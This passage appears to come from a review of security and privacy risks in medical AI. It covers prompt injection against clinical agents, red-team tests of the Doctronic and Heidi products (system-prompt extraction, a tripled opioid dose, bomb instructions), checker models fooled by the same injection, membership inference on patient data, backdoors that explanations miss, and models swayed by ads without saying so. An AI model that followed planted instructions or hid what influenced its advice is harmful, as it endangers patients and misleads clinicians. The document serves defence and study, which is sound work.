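Omar and colleagues studied this kind of error in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Some of the prompts were real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. The team presented each claim once in neutral form and ten times with a faulty argument, such as circular reasoning. If every model received every prompt, the test covered roughly 15,000 different claims.

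According to Science-Based Medicine, the models were far more likely to accept a false claim written in a physician's voice. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language. This is a serious problem for hospitals, where nearly every document is in clinical language.

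An earlier study from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, put invented medical details into simulated cases. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases. A warning in the prompt reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. Such a warning can help when the detail is impossible, such as a disease that doesn't exist, but it can't help much with a plausible lie about one patient's drugs, because nothing in the text shows that it is false.

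Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) call their attacks prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, but most of the attacks were false statements. They showed four models 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies and asked, for example, whether a needle was still inside the patient or whether anything was bleeding. They then added a false statement to the question, or captioned the video with text that looked like a detection program's status line. They ran every test three times, in February 2026.

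| Model | Accuracy without an attack | With a false statement in the question | With a false caption throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high (OpenAI) | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Random guessing would have scored about 40% on this mix of questions. Three of the models scored far below that, so they were following the false statement rather than guessing. A caption in a single frame had less effect, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to between 71% and 73%. That model's answers sometimes included a warning that the caption did not match the video.

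A model that ignored all text on a screen would be less useful, because operating theatre displays carry real readings, such as gas pressure. However, the model cannot check where a caption came from. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about how common such attacks are in practice.

### When the model can order, message or prescribe

An agent can do harm before anybody reads its output, whereas a model that only writes summaries can do harm only if somebody believes them. Suppose a clinic's agent answers patients' messages and has permission to search the health record and send email. It reads a message containing planted text that leads the model to write a search command. The software runs the search and adds several other patients' records to the model's input. The model then writes a command to email those records to an outside address, and the software sends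 the email. The agent has permission for each step, so ordinary access controls don't flag the attack.

BJGP Life's *Prompt injection attacks* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's mail and files. A prompt embedded in an email could lead the model to expose data beyond its permitted limits. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. A similar attack on an agent in a general practice could expose thousands of patients' histories, including mental health and safeguarding notes.

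An agent that can write to the medical record adds risks to treatment. Bettelheim writes that giving agents broad access could lead, for example, to modified doctors' orders, changed passwords and removed information. In the Imprivata survey he reports, 28% of health organizations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them. Of the respondents, 88% expected agents to do clinical and administrative work with at least some autonomy.

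### Doctronic and Heidi

Mindgard, a London company that sells security tests of AI systems, has published tests of two medical products that patients or clinicians use. Doctronic is a telehealth company whose chatbot advises patients and prepares them for video visits with its doctors. Since the winter of 2025–26, Utah has let a Doctronic system renew some prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval.

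*Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how Mindgard's testers got Doctronic's public chatbot to reveal its system prompt in January 2026, and then to accept false medical guidance attributed to official bodies that do not exist. The chatbot tripled its standard starting dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid, and gave false information about vaccines. The testers acted as the patient, so this was direct injection, which a drug seeker would have an obvious reason to try.

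The wrong dose then appeared in the note that the chatbot writes for the doctor before a video visit. The note did not show that the patient had supplied the guidance, so the dose looked like the chatbot's own recommendation. Doctronic's software also stored the note and added it to the model's instructions in later conversations, so the wrong dose was already there when the testers began a new one.

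Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, disputed that this put patients at risk. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), he said that the Utah system is structured differently from the chatbot Mindgard tested. It can only renew existing prescriptions for 190 listed drugs, checks doses against outside databases, and refers anything unusual to a doctor. In Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), he said that Doctronic excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin from all its programs, and that elsewhere in the country a licensed physician reviews every prescription.

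Mindgard requested no prescriptions and did not test the Utah system, so its findings neither confirm nor refute Pavelle's description. If the description is accurate, a manipulated conversation there could not produce an opioid prescription. But Pavelle's argument that the manipulation affected only a single session doesn't fit Mindgard's account of the stored note. A list of permitted drugs also doesn't protect a doctor from a misleading note. Mindgard did not test whether the doctor would notice the wrong dose.

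Doctronic's handling of the report is also a concern. Mindgard sent its findings on January 23, and a Doctronic staff member passed them to an internal team. Two days later an automated message closed the request. Mindgard replied that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish, and an automated message closed the request again.

In New Zealand's emergency departments, 1,250 doctors and front-line staff use Heidi, an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes. Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that Mindgard got Heidi to rewrite its own instructions, and that it then offered diagnoses and gave instructions for making drugs and bombs. Heidi's head of security replied that a user had to manipulate the tool deliberately in their own session, and that the company had already identified the problem and its fixes. The company and Health New Zealand said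 that the test exposed no patient data.

Heidi's reply is reasonable about the harm shown by this test, because a doctor who wants a bomb recipe has other sources, and manipulating one's own scribe does not alter anyone else's notes. It matters more whether a patient's speech, or a document the scribe reads, can change the note without the doctor's knowledge, but Green reports no test of that. Australian media reported that the country's medicines regulator was reviewing the product.

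### Defences inside the model

The simplest defence is to instruct the model to answer ethically. Clusmann and colleagues tested this on four models, using 54 attack scenarios for each. With the added instructions, the number of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 35 (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%). The other three models showed no significant improvement.

A reduction of this size is less useful against an attacker than against accidental errors, because an attacker can try again. An outsider who can send messages through a patient portal can easily send five. If each attempt independently has a 27.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is about 80%.

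Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for malicious content. This did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy received the same image and hidden text, so the same attack could work on it. Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend checking answers with several models, and Doctronic says it has a "guardian" model that monitors conversations. A checker might work better if it received only the proposed action and the structured record, without the suspect document, but Clusmann and colleagues did not test this.

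Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model to reason in steps and raising an alarm if the steps contradict the conclusion. In their test, models had to judge the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before deciding whether a clip showed bleeding. The false caption corrupted the intermediate judgements as well as the conclusion, so the two would often agree and both be wrong. Under attack, reasoning in steps raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini's from 50% to 37%. With ten clips and three runs each, these differences are uncertain.

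Another approach is to examine the model's internal values. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) extracts them from a medical model during injection attacks and turns them into words that a monitor can read. This requires white-box access, so a hospital with only black-box access cannot do it.

Developers can also train models to refuse more often, but the number of refusals is a poor measure of safety. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection run on 13 models, scores clinical harm separately from attack success because the two can diverge. A larger share of failures were moderately severe when the injection came through a retrieved document than when it came directly from the user. A defence could therefore look successful by blocking many mild failures while missing the few that would injure someone. It could also refuse legitimate questions, which can also harm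 patients.

### Defences outside the model

No known training makes a model reliably ignore planted commands, so the stronger defences limit what can happen after it follows one. A hospital can keep the model that reads untrusted text separate from the agent that can act. The first model, which has no tools, reads a letter and fills in a form with fixed fields for drugs, doses and allergies. Ordinary software checks that each field holds a permitted value, and only the form reaches the agent that can place orders. The form has no field for a planted command to email records, but a false dose can still get through if it is a permitted value. *Why Trust Your Agent?* likewise recommends fixed formats for inputs and outputs but notes that injection can still influence a model's decision within the format.

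Minimal permissions limit the damage further. Sean Kelly of Imprivata proposes credentials that let an agent do a given task only for a set time. The time limit probably matters less than restricting what the agent can access and send, because an agent can copy many records in a minute. If an agent summarising one patient's letter can open only that patient's record and cannot send anything outside the hospital, planted text can spoil that summary without exposing the rest of the database. Neither Kelly nor the survey gives a measured effect for these limits. Their benefit follows from the design, provided the software enforces them and the model cannot change them.

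Fixed drug-safety rules work the same way. Seven of the 12 scenarios in Lee and colleagues' experiment involve prescription drugs: oxycodone in four, and meperidine, thalidomide and methotrexate in one each. A rule that allows only renewals, like the one Pavelle describes, would block an order in all seven unless the patient already had a prescription for the drug. The other five involve red ginseng, which patients can buy for themselves, so no prescribing rule would stop them from following advice to take it.

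Such rules work only if the data they check is reliable. A rule against thalidomide in pregnancy fails if the software takes the patient's pregnancy status from the falsified letter. The software should use the hospital's own test result or a doctor's entry, and stop if it finds neither. Doctronic says the Utah system takes prescriptions from medical records and state data rather than from the conversation, which is the right principle. These rules suit a narrow task such as renewing prescriptions. An agent that helps with any request on a ward would need far more of them, and someone would have to keep them all up to date.

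Human approval can catch what the rules miss, but its value depends on what the person sees. A doctor who approves a polished summary is unlikely to notice a missing drug, and Zhang and colleagues warn that watching the video display is not a sufficient safeguard in surgery. Approval is more useful when the software shows the exact action and where the information came from, for example "start 30 mg, dose taken from a patient's message". Requests for approval should also be rare, because staff who receive 200 a day will start to approve them without reading.

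A hospital needs logs to find out how far an attack has spread, although they do not prevent one. A useful log records each document the model read, each command it issued and anyone who approved it. When staff discover a planted letter, they can look up every summary and order that followed from it, including summaries that models read later. The log must be kept where neither the agent nor the user can change or delete it. Mindgard reported that a Doctronic user could delete the manipulated conversation while the note it had produced stayed in the system.

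## Extracting patient information from a trained model

A clinical model can reveal information about patients even if nobody has tampered with it. Its weights are fitted to patients' records, and some records affect its outputs in ways an outsider can detect. Membership inference attacks use these effects to work out whether a given patient's data were in the training set.

### How an attacker reads one score

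Training a model on a record makes it more confident about that record. Suppose a heart-rhythm model's training data include one woman's electrocardiogram (ECG). The model may give her correct diagnosis a probability of 94%, while a model trained without her ECG would typically give it 73%. High confidence alone doesn't prove that an ECG was in the training data, because some ECGs are so easy to classify that every model is confident about them. The attacker needs to know what score to expect for her ECG both with and without it in the training data.

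Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, treat this as a choice between two hypotheses and compare them with a likelihood ratio:

Λ = p(s | trained with the record) / p(s | trained without the record)

Here s is the model's score for the record. To estimate the two probabilities, the attacker trains "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes the usual scale, s = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis. On this scale the scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each group.

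Suppose the shadow models' scores average 3.0 when the woman's ECG is in the training data and 1.0 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The hospital's model gives 94%, so s is 2.75 and Λ is about 400. For a man with a more typical ECG, the averages might be 2.8 and 2.6. The same score then gives a Λ of 1.04, from which the attacker learns almost nothing.

A ratio of 400 multiplies the attacker's initial odds that the woman was in the training set by 400, rather than their certainty. If they initially thought there was a 50% chance, they are now 99.8% sure. If they had picked her from a population in which one person in 1,000 was in the training set, they are only 29% sure.

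The hospital sees very little of this attack, because the attacker submits one genuine record and reads one score, as a clinician would, then does the rest on their own computers. Some attackers also submit shifted or flipped copies of an image, which improves the estimate but leaves a slightly more unusual pattern in the log. Dong-Ilbo's *AI가 개인정보 유출… 또다른 통로될 수도* (2026) points out that anyone who can pass as a normal user can try the attack.

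### What the attacker must already have

According to the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, the patient's record, and computers running models built on the same type of data. Carlini and colleagues describe a version of the attack that also assumes the attacker knows the record's correct label.

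The attacker must already have a patient's medical record, so the attack reveals only that the record was in the training set. How much this tells the attacker about the patient depends on who else was in the set. The Munich researchers give the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A stolen blood test may not show that the patient has cancer, but its presence in that training set strongly suggests it. According to laSexta's *La IA médica puede exponer la privacidad de pacientes con enfermedades raras*, Moritz Knolle, one of the researchers, told the Spanish science news agency SINC that being in a training set could also reveal Huntington's disease, depression or attendance at a specialised clinic.

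Ben Glocker of Imperial College London told Ruth Ntumba, in a report for the college, that knowing a patient's record was in the training set may reveal little if the model was trained on the general population. This knowledge also adds little if the stolen record already names the disease. The attack is most damaging when the attacker holds a record that reveals little by itself, such as a routine blood test, and the training set comes from a sensitive group.

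Removing names from the training data does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker matches the record rather than the name. *De-identification is not enough* tested a model trained on 8,066 de-identified hospital notes to assign diagnosis codes. The attack distinguished notes in the training set from other notes with an AUROC of 0.79. Cutting each note from 4,000 tokens to 1,500 lowered the AUROC only to 0.76 and made the model worse at assigning codes.

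### Why the average looks safe

Suppose an attacker can tell whether a patient was in the training set with 50.5% accuracy for 9,900 patients and 99% accuracy for another 100. The average is

(9,900 × 0.505 + 100 × 0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 51%.

A developer who reports 51% will probably conclude that the model is safe, since guessing gives 50%, but it is not safe for the 100 patients. Average accuracy can also exaggerate the risk. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack on a classifier of everyday pictures and found an average accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of pictures that the attack most confidently labelled as members, it was right only 48% of the time. They recommend measuring how many members an attack finds when it wrongly labels no more than, say, one non-member in 1,000 as a member.

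*Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured the privacy risk for each patient separately. It used seven clinical datasets, which included chest X-rays, skin photographs, mammograms, ECGs and emergency department records. One held 21,799 ECGs and another held 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Dong-A Ilbo reports that the team trained 200 models for each dataset, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given patient's data and about 100 were not, which let the team measure how well an attacker could tell whether a model had been trained on that patient's data.

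The attacks did little better than guessing over whole datasets, but for some patients they were almost always right. Larger models exposed more people. In the skin dataset, the share of patients whom the attack identified perfectly rose from one in 10,000 to one in 10 as the models grew. According to laSexta, Knolle told SINC that the attacks also work with little computing power and that he thinks they are feasible in the real world.

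The "almost always right" result comes from tests in which half of the patients were in each model's training set. If a patient had only a one in 1,000 chance of being in the training set, an attacker who is right 99% of the time would be only 9% sure that the patient was in it after a positive result. A hospital insider who knows which clinic supplied the data starts with much better odds.

The patients most at risk tended to come from groups with few members in the data. Dong-A Ilbo reports that in the emergency department records, Black patients were 31% more common among the most exposed 1% of records than in the full dataset, patients with cancer 18% more common, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, 126% more common. A Medicaid patient's record had about a 2.3% chance of being in that top 1%. The disparity is real, but most Medicaid patients were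 not in the most exposed group, and a hospital could not protect the exposed patients by focusing on one or two demographic groups. Knolle said the team had at first found no clear pattern among the highest-risk cases.

### Memorisation can affect later care

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, which examines what happens when patients whose data trained a model return to the hospital. Again using 200 models per dataset, they compared predictions on a patient's later records from models trained on the earlier records and models that were not. Most differences were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss it. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and the simulation didn't include a clinician who might have caught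 them. De-identification makes the problem harder to fix, because the hospital can't easily tell which returning patients were in the training data.

In the same study, which used emergency department records, including a patient's data significantly changed the predictions for 93.5% of training records with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), 3.6% with a neural network and 0.8% with logistic regression. Logistic regression, the most readable of the three, memorised least, but the random forest memorised far more than the neural network, so a hospital cannot judge the risk from how modern or complex a model looks.

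### Language models that repeat health records

A language model can reproduce text from its training data, which can reveal more than whether a patient's record was in that data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to suggest diagnoses. After fine-tuning, the model's first suggestion was correct in 54.8% of test cases, up from 48.6%.

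In 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The names can belong to doctors as well as patients, and some of the dates and ages may be correct by chance. The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records. They found 30 protected items that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use or a family bereavement.

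The fine-tuned model repeated more of a patient's record when it was given a longer excerpt to start from. With 50 tokens of input, 2.3% of its outputs contained a run of 30 consecutive tokens from the record, and with 500 tokens, 28% did. But the original model, before fine-tuning, also produced such runs in 7.2% of cases with 500 tokens, so part of the 28% is probably standard hospital phrasing. Someone who has 500 tokens of a patient's record also already knows a good deal about the patient.

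Li and colleagues deliberately left in the records the identifying details that hospitals normally remove before training. Their results therefore show what a model can retain, but don't estimate how much a typical hospital model leaks. Still, the 30 missed items show that removal software is imperfect, and a rare diagnosis can identify a patient even when the name has been removed.

Stopping the training early would not have solved the problem, because memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorised either. In a separate test on medical guidelines, up to 87% of the memorised passages were the same before and after further fine-tuning.

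### Explanations as a second source of leaks

Vendors often add post hoc explanations to make an opaque model easier to trust, but these give an attacker more information than the model's score alone. Many explanations assign each input a number for how much it affected the output. *DeepLeak* (2026) summarises why these numbers can reveal whether a record was used in training. When a model is confident, small changes to the input barely affect its output, so the numbers are small and vary little. Models tend to be more confident about training records, so low variation hints that a record was one of them. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reports that explanations based on raw gradients generally leaked more information than those from two more refined methods, which also leaked some.

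Counterfactual explanations describe a similar case with a different result, for example "this patient would have been low-risk with a lactate of 1.5". Realistic counterfactuals can resemble real patients in the training set. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, inferred whether records were in the training set from a set of counterfactuals alone, without access to the model. A hospital that published such examples in a report could therefore leak patient information even if it kept the model private.

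Some explanations show the user the training cases that most influenced an output. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that no inference is needed to extract these cases. It found that explanation methods which test the model on altered inputs are comparatively resistant to membership inference, but those inputs can be so unlike real ones that the explanation becomes less faithful to the model.

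### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one patient can affect the finished model. At each training step, the software works out how each patient's data would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, sums the changes and adds random noise. The noise is large enough to blur one patient's contribution but, ideally, not a pattern that thousands of patients share.

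The promise is that, for any set S of possible models,

P(model in S | with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S | without the patient) + δ,

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure, which Knolle and colleagues set to one divided by the size of the training set. If δ is ignored, the likelihood ratio from the start of this section can never exceed e^ε, however clever the attacker is.

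| ε | Largest possible likelihood ratio | Attacker's greatest certainty, starting from 50% | Starting from one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 96% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far short of them. But differential privacy with an ε of 10 guarantees very little, so a hospital should ask any vendor that advertises differential privacy what ε it used.

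It should also ask whether the privacy guarantee covers each patient or each record. If it covers each record and a patient contributed ten ECGs, the limit for that patient is e^(10ε), so an ε of 1 gives the protection in the last row of the table. In the follow-up study, Knolle and colleagues found that record-level protection left significant memorisation even at an ε of 1. With patient-level protection, at most two later records showed an effect at any setting, including an ε of 1,000, where the formal guarantee is meaningless. The earlier records, which a membership attacker would use, were less well protected at weak settings. In one ECG dataset, 74,070 still showed an effect at an ε of 1,000.

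### What it costs, and who pays

In the follow-up study, accuracy on new patients fell as differential privacy was made stronger. This conflicts with a statement by Georg Kaissis, a senior author of the *Nature* study and an author of the follow-up, who said in the Munich university's account that differential privacy does not affect a model's calculations. It also conflicts with Physics World's report that the method maintains diagnostic accuracy. The follow-up's researchers think they overestimated the loss of accuracy, because their patient-level version discarded all but one record per patient. They also had to shrink their model from 14 million weights to 1.9 million to limit the computing required, so the loss for a large model remains uncertain.

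Small groups probably lose the most accuracy. Suppose the noise in one training step is as large as the greatest possible contribution of 20 patients. A pattern shared by 2,000 patients can then be up to 100 times as large as the noise, while one shared by 10 patients can be at most half as large. Averaging over many steps reduces the noise, but the rare pattern is still at a disadvantage. Knolle and colleagues cite work by Feldman and Zhang suggesting that a model may need to memorise some unusual cases to be as accurate as possible. Patients with rare diseases could therefore face a choice between a model that exposes their data and one that diagnoses them less well. The follow-up study did not break down its results by group, so it did not measure this loss.

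### Limiting queries and hiding scores

Limiting the number of queries does not reduce accuracy, but it mainly hinders an attacker who wants to check thousands of people. Checking one patient may take only one query, which no workable limit would block.

*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes rounding or truncating the scores as a defence. Rounding gives the most protection to patients who were already hardly exposed, as the ECG example shows. Rounding to the nearest 10% would hide the small difference between the man's typical scores of 94% and 93%, since both become 90%. The woman's typical scores of 95% and 73% would become 100% and 70%, which are still easy to tell apart.

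Showing only "flagged" or "not flagged" hides more, but it also withholds information clinicians may need, and a risk score is of little use without its number. Some attacks need only the final label, and the 2025 review of explanations cites work in which feature-importance values made these attacks stronger. A vendor that hides the score but displays an explanation may therefore undo much of the benefit. Carlini and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have broken many defences that lack a mathematical guarantee.

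Explanations can also weaken differential privacy in practice. *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that exposing counterfactuals substantially reduced the protection differential privacy gave against membership inference. The formal privacy limit still holds for any explanation computed from the protected model alone, so these explanations can only bring an attack closer to the limit. The limit doesn't cover explanations that also use the original training records.

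Knolle advises hospitals to first ask what an attacker would learn by finding out that a patient's data was used to train the model, and to take no further measures if this would reveal nothing sensitive. For a model trained on a sensitive group of patients, restricting access to staff who need it is a sensible minimum, though it does not stop a dishonest employee. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run unlimited queries and see the full scores, so only protection built in during training still works.

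## Whether explanations and clinicians can reveal an attack

Post hoc explanations can leak patient data, but they may also help people notice tampering. If a heat map shows that a tumour detector relied on a mark in the corner of an X-ray, the radiologist can ask what the mark is. Even without an explanation, the radiologist may see a tumour that the model missed and overrule it. Detecting an attack depends heavily on how well these two checks work when nobody can interpret the model itself.

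### How software produces an explanation

A saliency map colours the pixels of a scan according to how strongly they affect the model's score. The simplest kind uses a gradient, as the faint attacks on scans do, and colours most strongly the pixels where a small change would move the score most. If the model is a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is the list of weights, so the map would look the same for every patient. Such a map shows which pixels the model is sensitive to, and these may differ from the pixels that produced a particular patient's score.

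SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the difference between a patient's score and a baseline score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee adapted it in 2017 from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The software starts with a baseline patient, switches the inputs to the real patient's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. It then averages over every possible order:

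φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs already switched when input i's turn comes, and v(S) is the model's output at that point.

Suppose a tampered model predicts the risk of dying in hospital. The baseline prediction is 10%. A high lactate alone raises it to 30%, low blood pressure alone raises it to 20%, and both together raise it to 60%. The attacker has planted a backdoor that lowers the prediction to 5% whenever the record contains a certain billing code. If a patient has high lactate, low blood pressure and that billing code, the model predicts a risk of 5%.

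| Order of switching | Lactate | Blood pressure | Billing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, pressure, code | +20 | +30 | −55 |
| Lactate, code, pressure | +20 | 0 | −25 |
| Pressure, lactate, code | +40 | +10 | −55 |
| Pressure, code, lactate | 0 | +10 | −15 |
| Code, lactate, pressure | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Code, pressure, lactate | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +13.3 | +8.3 | −26.7 |

Apart from rounding, the three averages add up to −5, the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline. When a model has many inputs, there are too many orders to try them all, so the software usually estimates the averages.

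### Tampering that an explanation can and cannot show

The billing code has the largest effect in this example, and a doctor would have good reason to ask why it lowered the predicted risk for a very sick patient. Heat maps have exposed a similar but accidental fault. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays and found that some maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the image. A visible trigger in the corner of a scan would probably stand out too.

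But somebody has to look at the explanation for a patient who has the trigger. For everyone else, the billing code is absent, as it is in the baseline, so its SHAP value is zero. In the earlier cancer example, four of 20,000 scans a year carry the trigger. If the hospital checked 500 heat maps at random, it would have a 90% chance of missing all four. Software that draws heat maps only for scans it flags would draw none for these four, because the backdoor makes the model call them normal.

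A trigger or attack pattern spread across the whole image is harder to see. The faint pattern in the earlier calculation lowered z, the score before the model converts it to a probability, by 1.97. Over 50,176 pixels, that is about 0.00004 per pixel. If a tumour of 30 by 30 pixels raises z by 2, each of its pixels contributes about 0.0022, more than 50 times as much. On a heatmap with a colour scale that suits the tumour, the pattern would look like background, even though it almost cancels the tumour's effect on z.

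Tampering aimed at a group of patients can also escape notice. Kulkarni and colleagues poisoned models to miss pneumonia in women, among other groups. A model can infer a patient's sex from the image, and a heat map might highlight the chest in both men and women because the signs of sex and pneumonia overlap. In a risk score that uses sex as an input, SHAP could show its effect. If the developer has removed sex, the effect can spread over height, haemoglobin and other measurements that are in the model for good medical reasons. Comparing miss rates for men and women would show the problem more directly.

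### Whether explanations match the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. One test of faithfulness replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers. A faithful heat map should then change completely, because the model no longer detects anything. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on everyday pictures and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same heat map.

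In 2021, Arun and colleagues applied this test and several others to eight saliency methods on chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with human experts at locating disease on chest X-rays. Even the best method, Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than the experts, and the gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

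However, comparing a map with an expert's outline doesn't show whether the map is faithful, meaning that it highlights what the model relied on. If a model relies on a marker in the corner of the image, a faithful map should highlight the marker and will score badly for missing the diseased lung. A map that highlighted the lungs regardless of what the model relied on would score better and would hide the tampering.

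Another study by Adebayo and colleagues, from 2022, comes closer to a test for backdoors. They trained models to rely on planted image artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also indicated reliance on an artefact that the model didn't use, so a security team that investigated every odd explanation would get false alarms.

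Language models can explain their answers, but the explanations may leave out something that affected the answer. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 medical scenarios, with and without a drug advertisement before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it, but mentioned the advertisement as a factor in only 30% of responses.

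The 30% figure doesn't prove that the stated reasons were unfaithful, because the models would often have chosen the drug anyway. On average, the advertisement accounted for about 13 of every 48 choices, or 27%. More worryingly, in four cases the model went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The advertisements did not make the models recommend drugs that lacked supporting evidence, so a doctor reading a single answer would have seen nothing wrong. Someone who wanted to favour one company's drug could aim for this effect.

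An attacker may also be able to manipulate the explanation itself, so that a tampered model appears to rely on sound medical features.

### The dispute over individual patients

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. A bright area on a heat map of the chest might reflect pneumonia, the outline of the heart or a texture left by the X-ray machine, and the clinician has to guess which. They recommended testing models thoroughly, both where developers built them and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations.

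Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations against an objection by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. They reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact, much as scientists learn from simplified models. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

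In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. The radiologists with heat maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 participants also diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone.

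But Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of checking it. In one study they cite, explanations that gave no real insight raised users' reported trust about as much as genuine ones.

The case for explanations is reasonable for ordinary errors, since even an imperfect heat map can draw attention to a lesion, but it is weaker for tampering. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations may not reveal when a model relies on a spurious feature, and a trigger is a spurious feature. Rudin's objection also matters more for tampering. If a simplified account of a model agrees with it on 99.9% of 20,000 scans, it can still be wrong about 20 of them, which could include all four that carry the trigger.

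But the testing that Ghassemi and colleagues recommend can also miss a backdoor. A security team should therefore investigate a strange explanation but shouldn't take a normal-looking one as evidence that a model is sound.

### Models that people can read

Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. With a readable model, a reviewer could find the billing code without waiting for a patient whose record contains it.

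In a 2015 study of pneumonia, Caruana and colleagues used a readable model that added up a separate curve for each input, plus a few curves for pairs of inputs. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their survival, so the pattern was real but dangerous to act on. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see the rule and remove it. The model's AUROC was about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, so readability did not measurably reduce its performance.

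Readable models of images are harder to build. In 2024 Donnelly and colleagues tested AsymMirai, a simplified version of the Mirai model, which predicts breast cancer from mammograms. AsymMirai bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breasts. Its AUROC for cancer within one year was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. AsymMirai still uses a neural network to turn pixels into the features it compares, and that network could contain a hidden backdoor.

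Some tampering would be hard to recognise even in a fully readable model. False labels may only reduce the weight of a legitimate input, such as lactate, and a reviewer who doesn't know the correct weight would have no reason to object. An attacker could also use a real but misleading pattern, like the one for asthma, as cover. Neither Caruana's team nor Donnelly's planted a backdoor and asked reviewers to find it, so their work doesn't test the security benefit, which is inferred from the design.

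For risk scores built from health records, readable models are a good choice if they are about as accurate as the alternatives, because reviewers can inspect them. For scans, a hospital considering a readable model would have to weigh a loss of accuracy that affects patients every day against the risk of attacks whose frequency nobody knows.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

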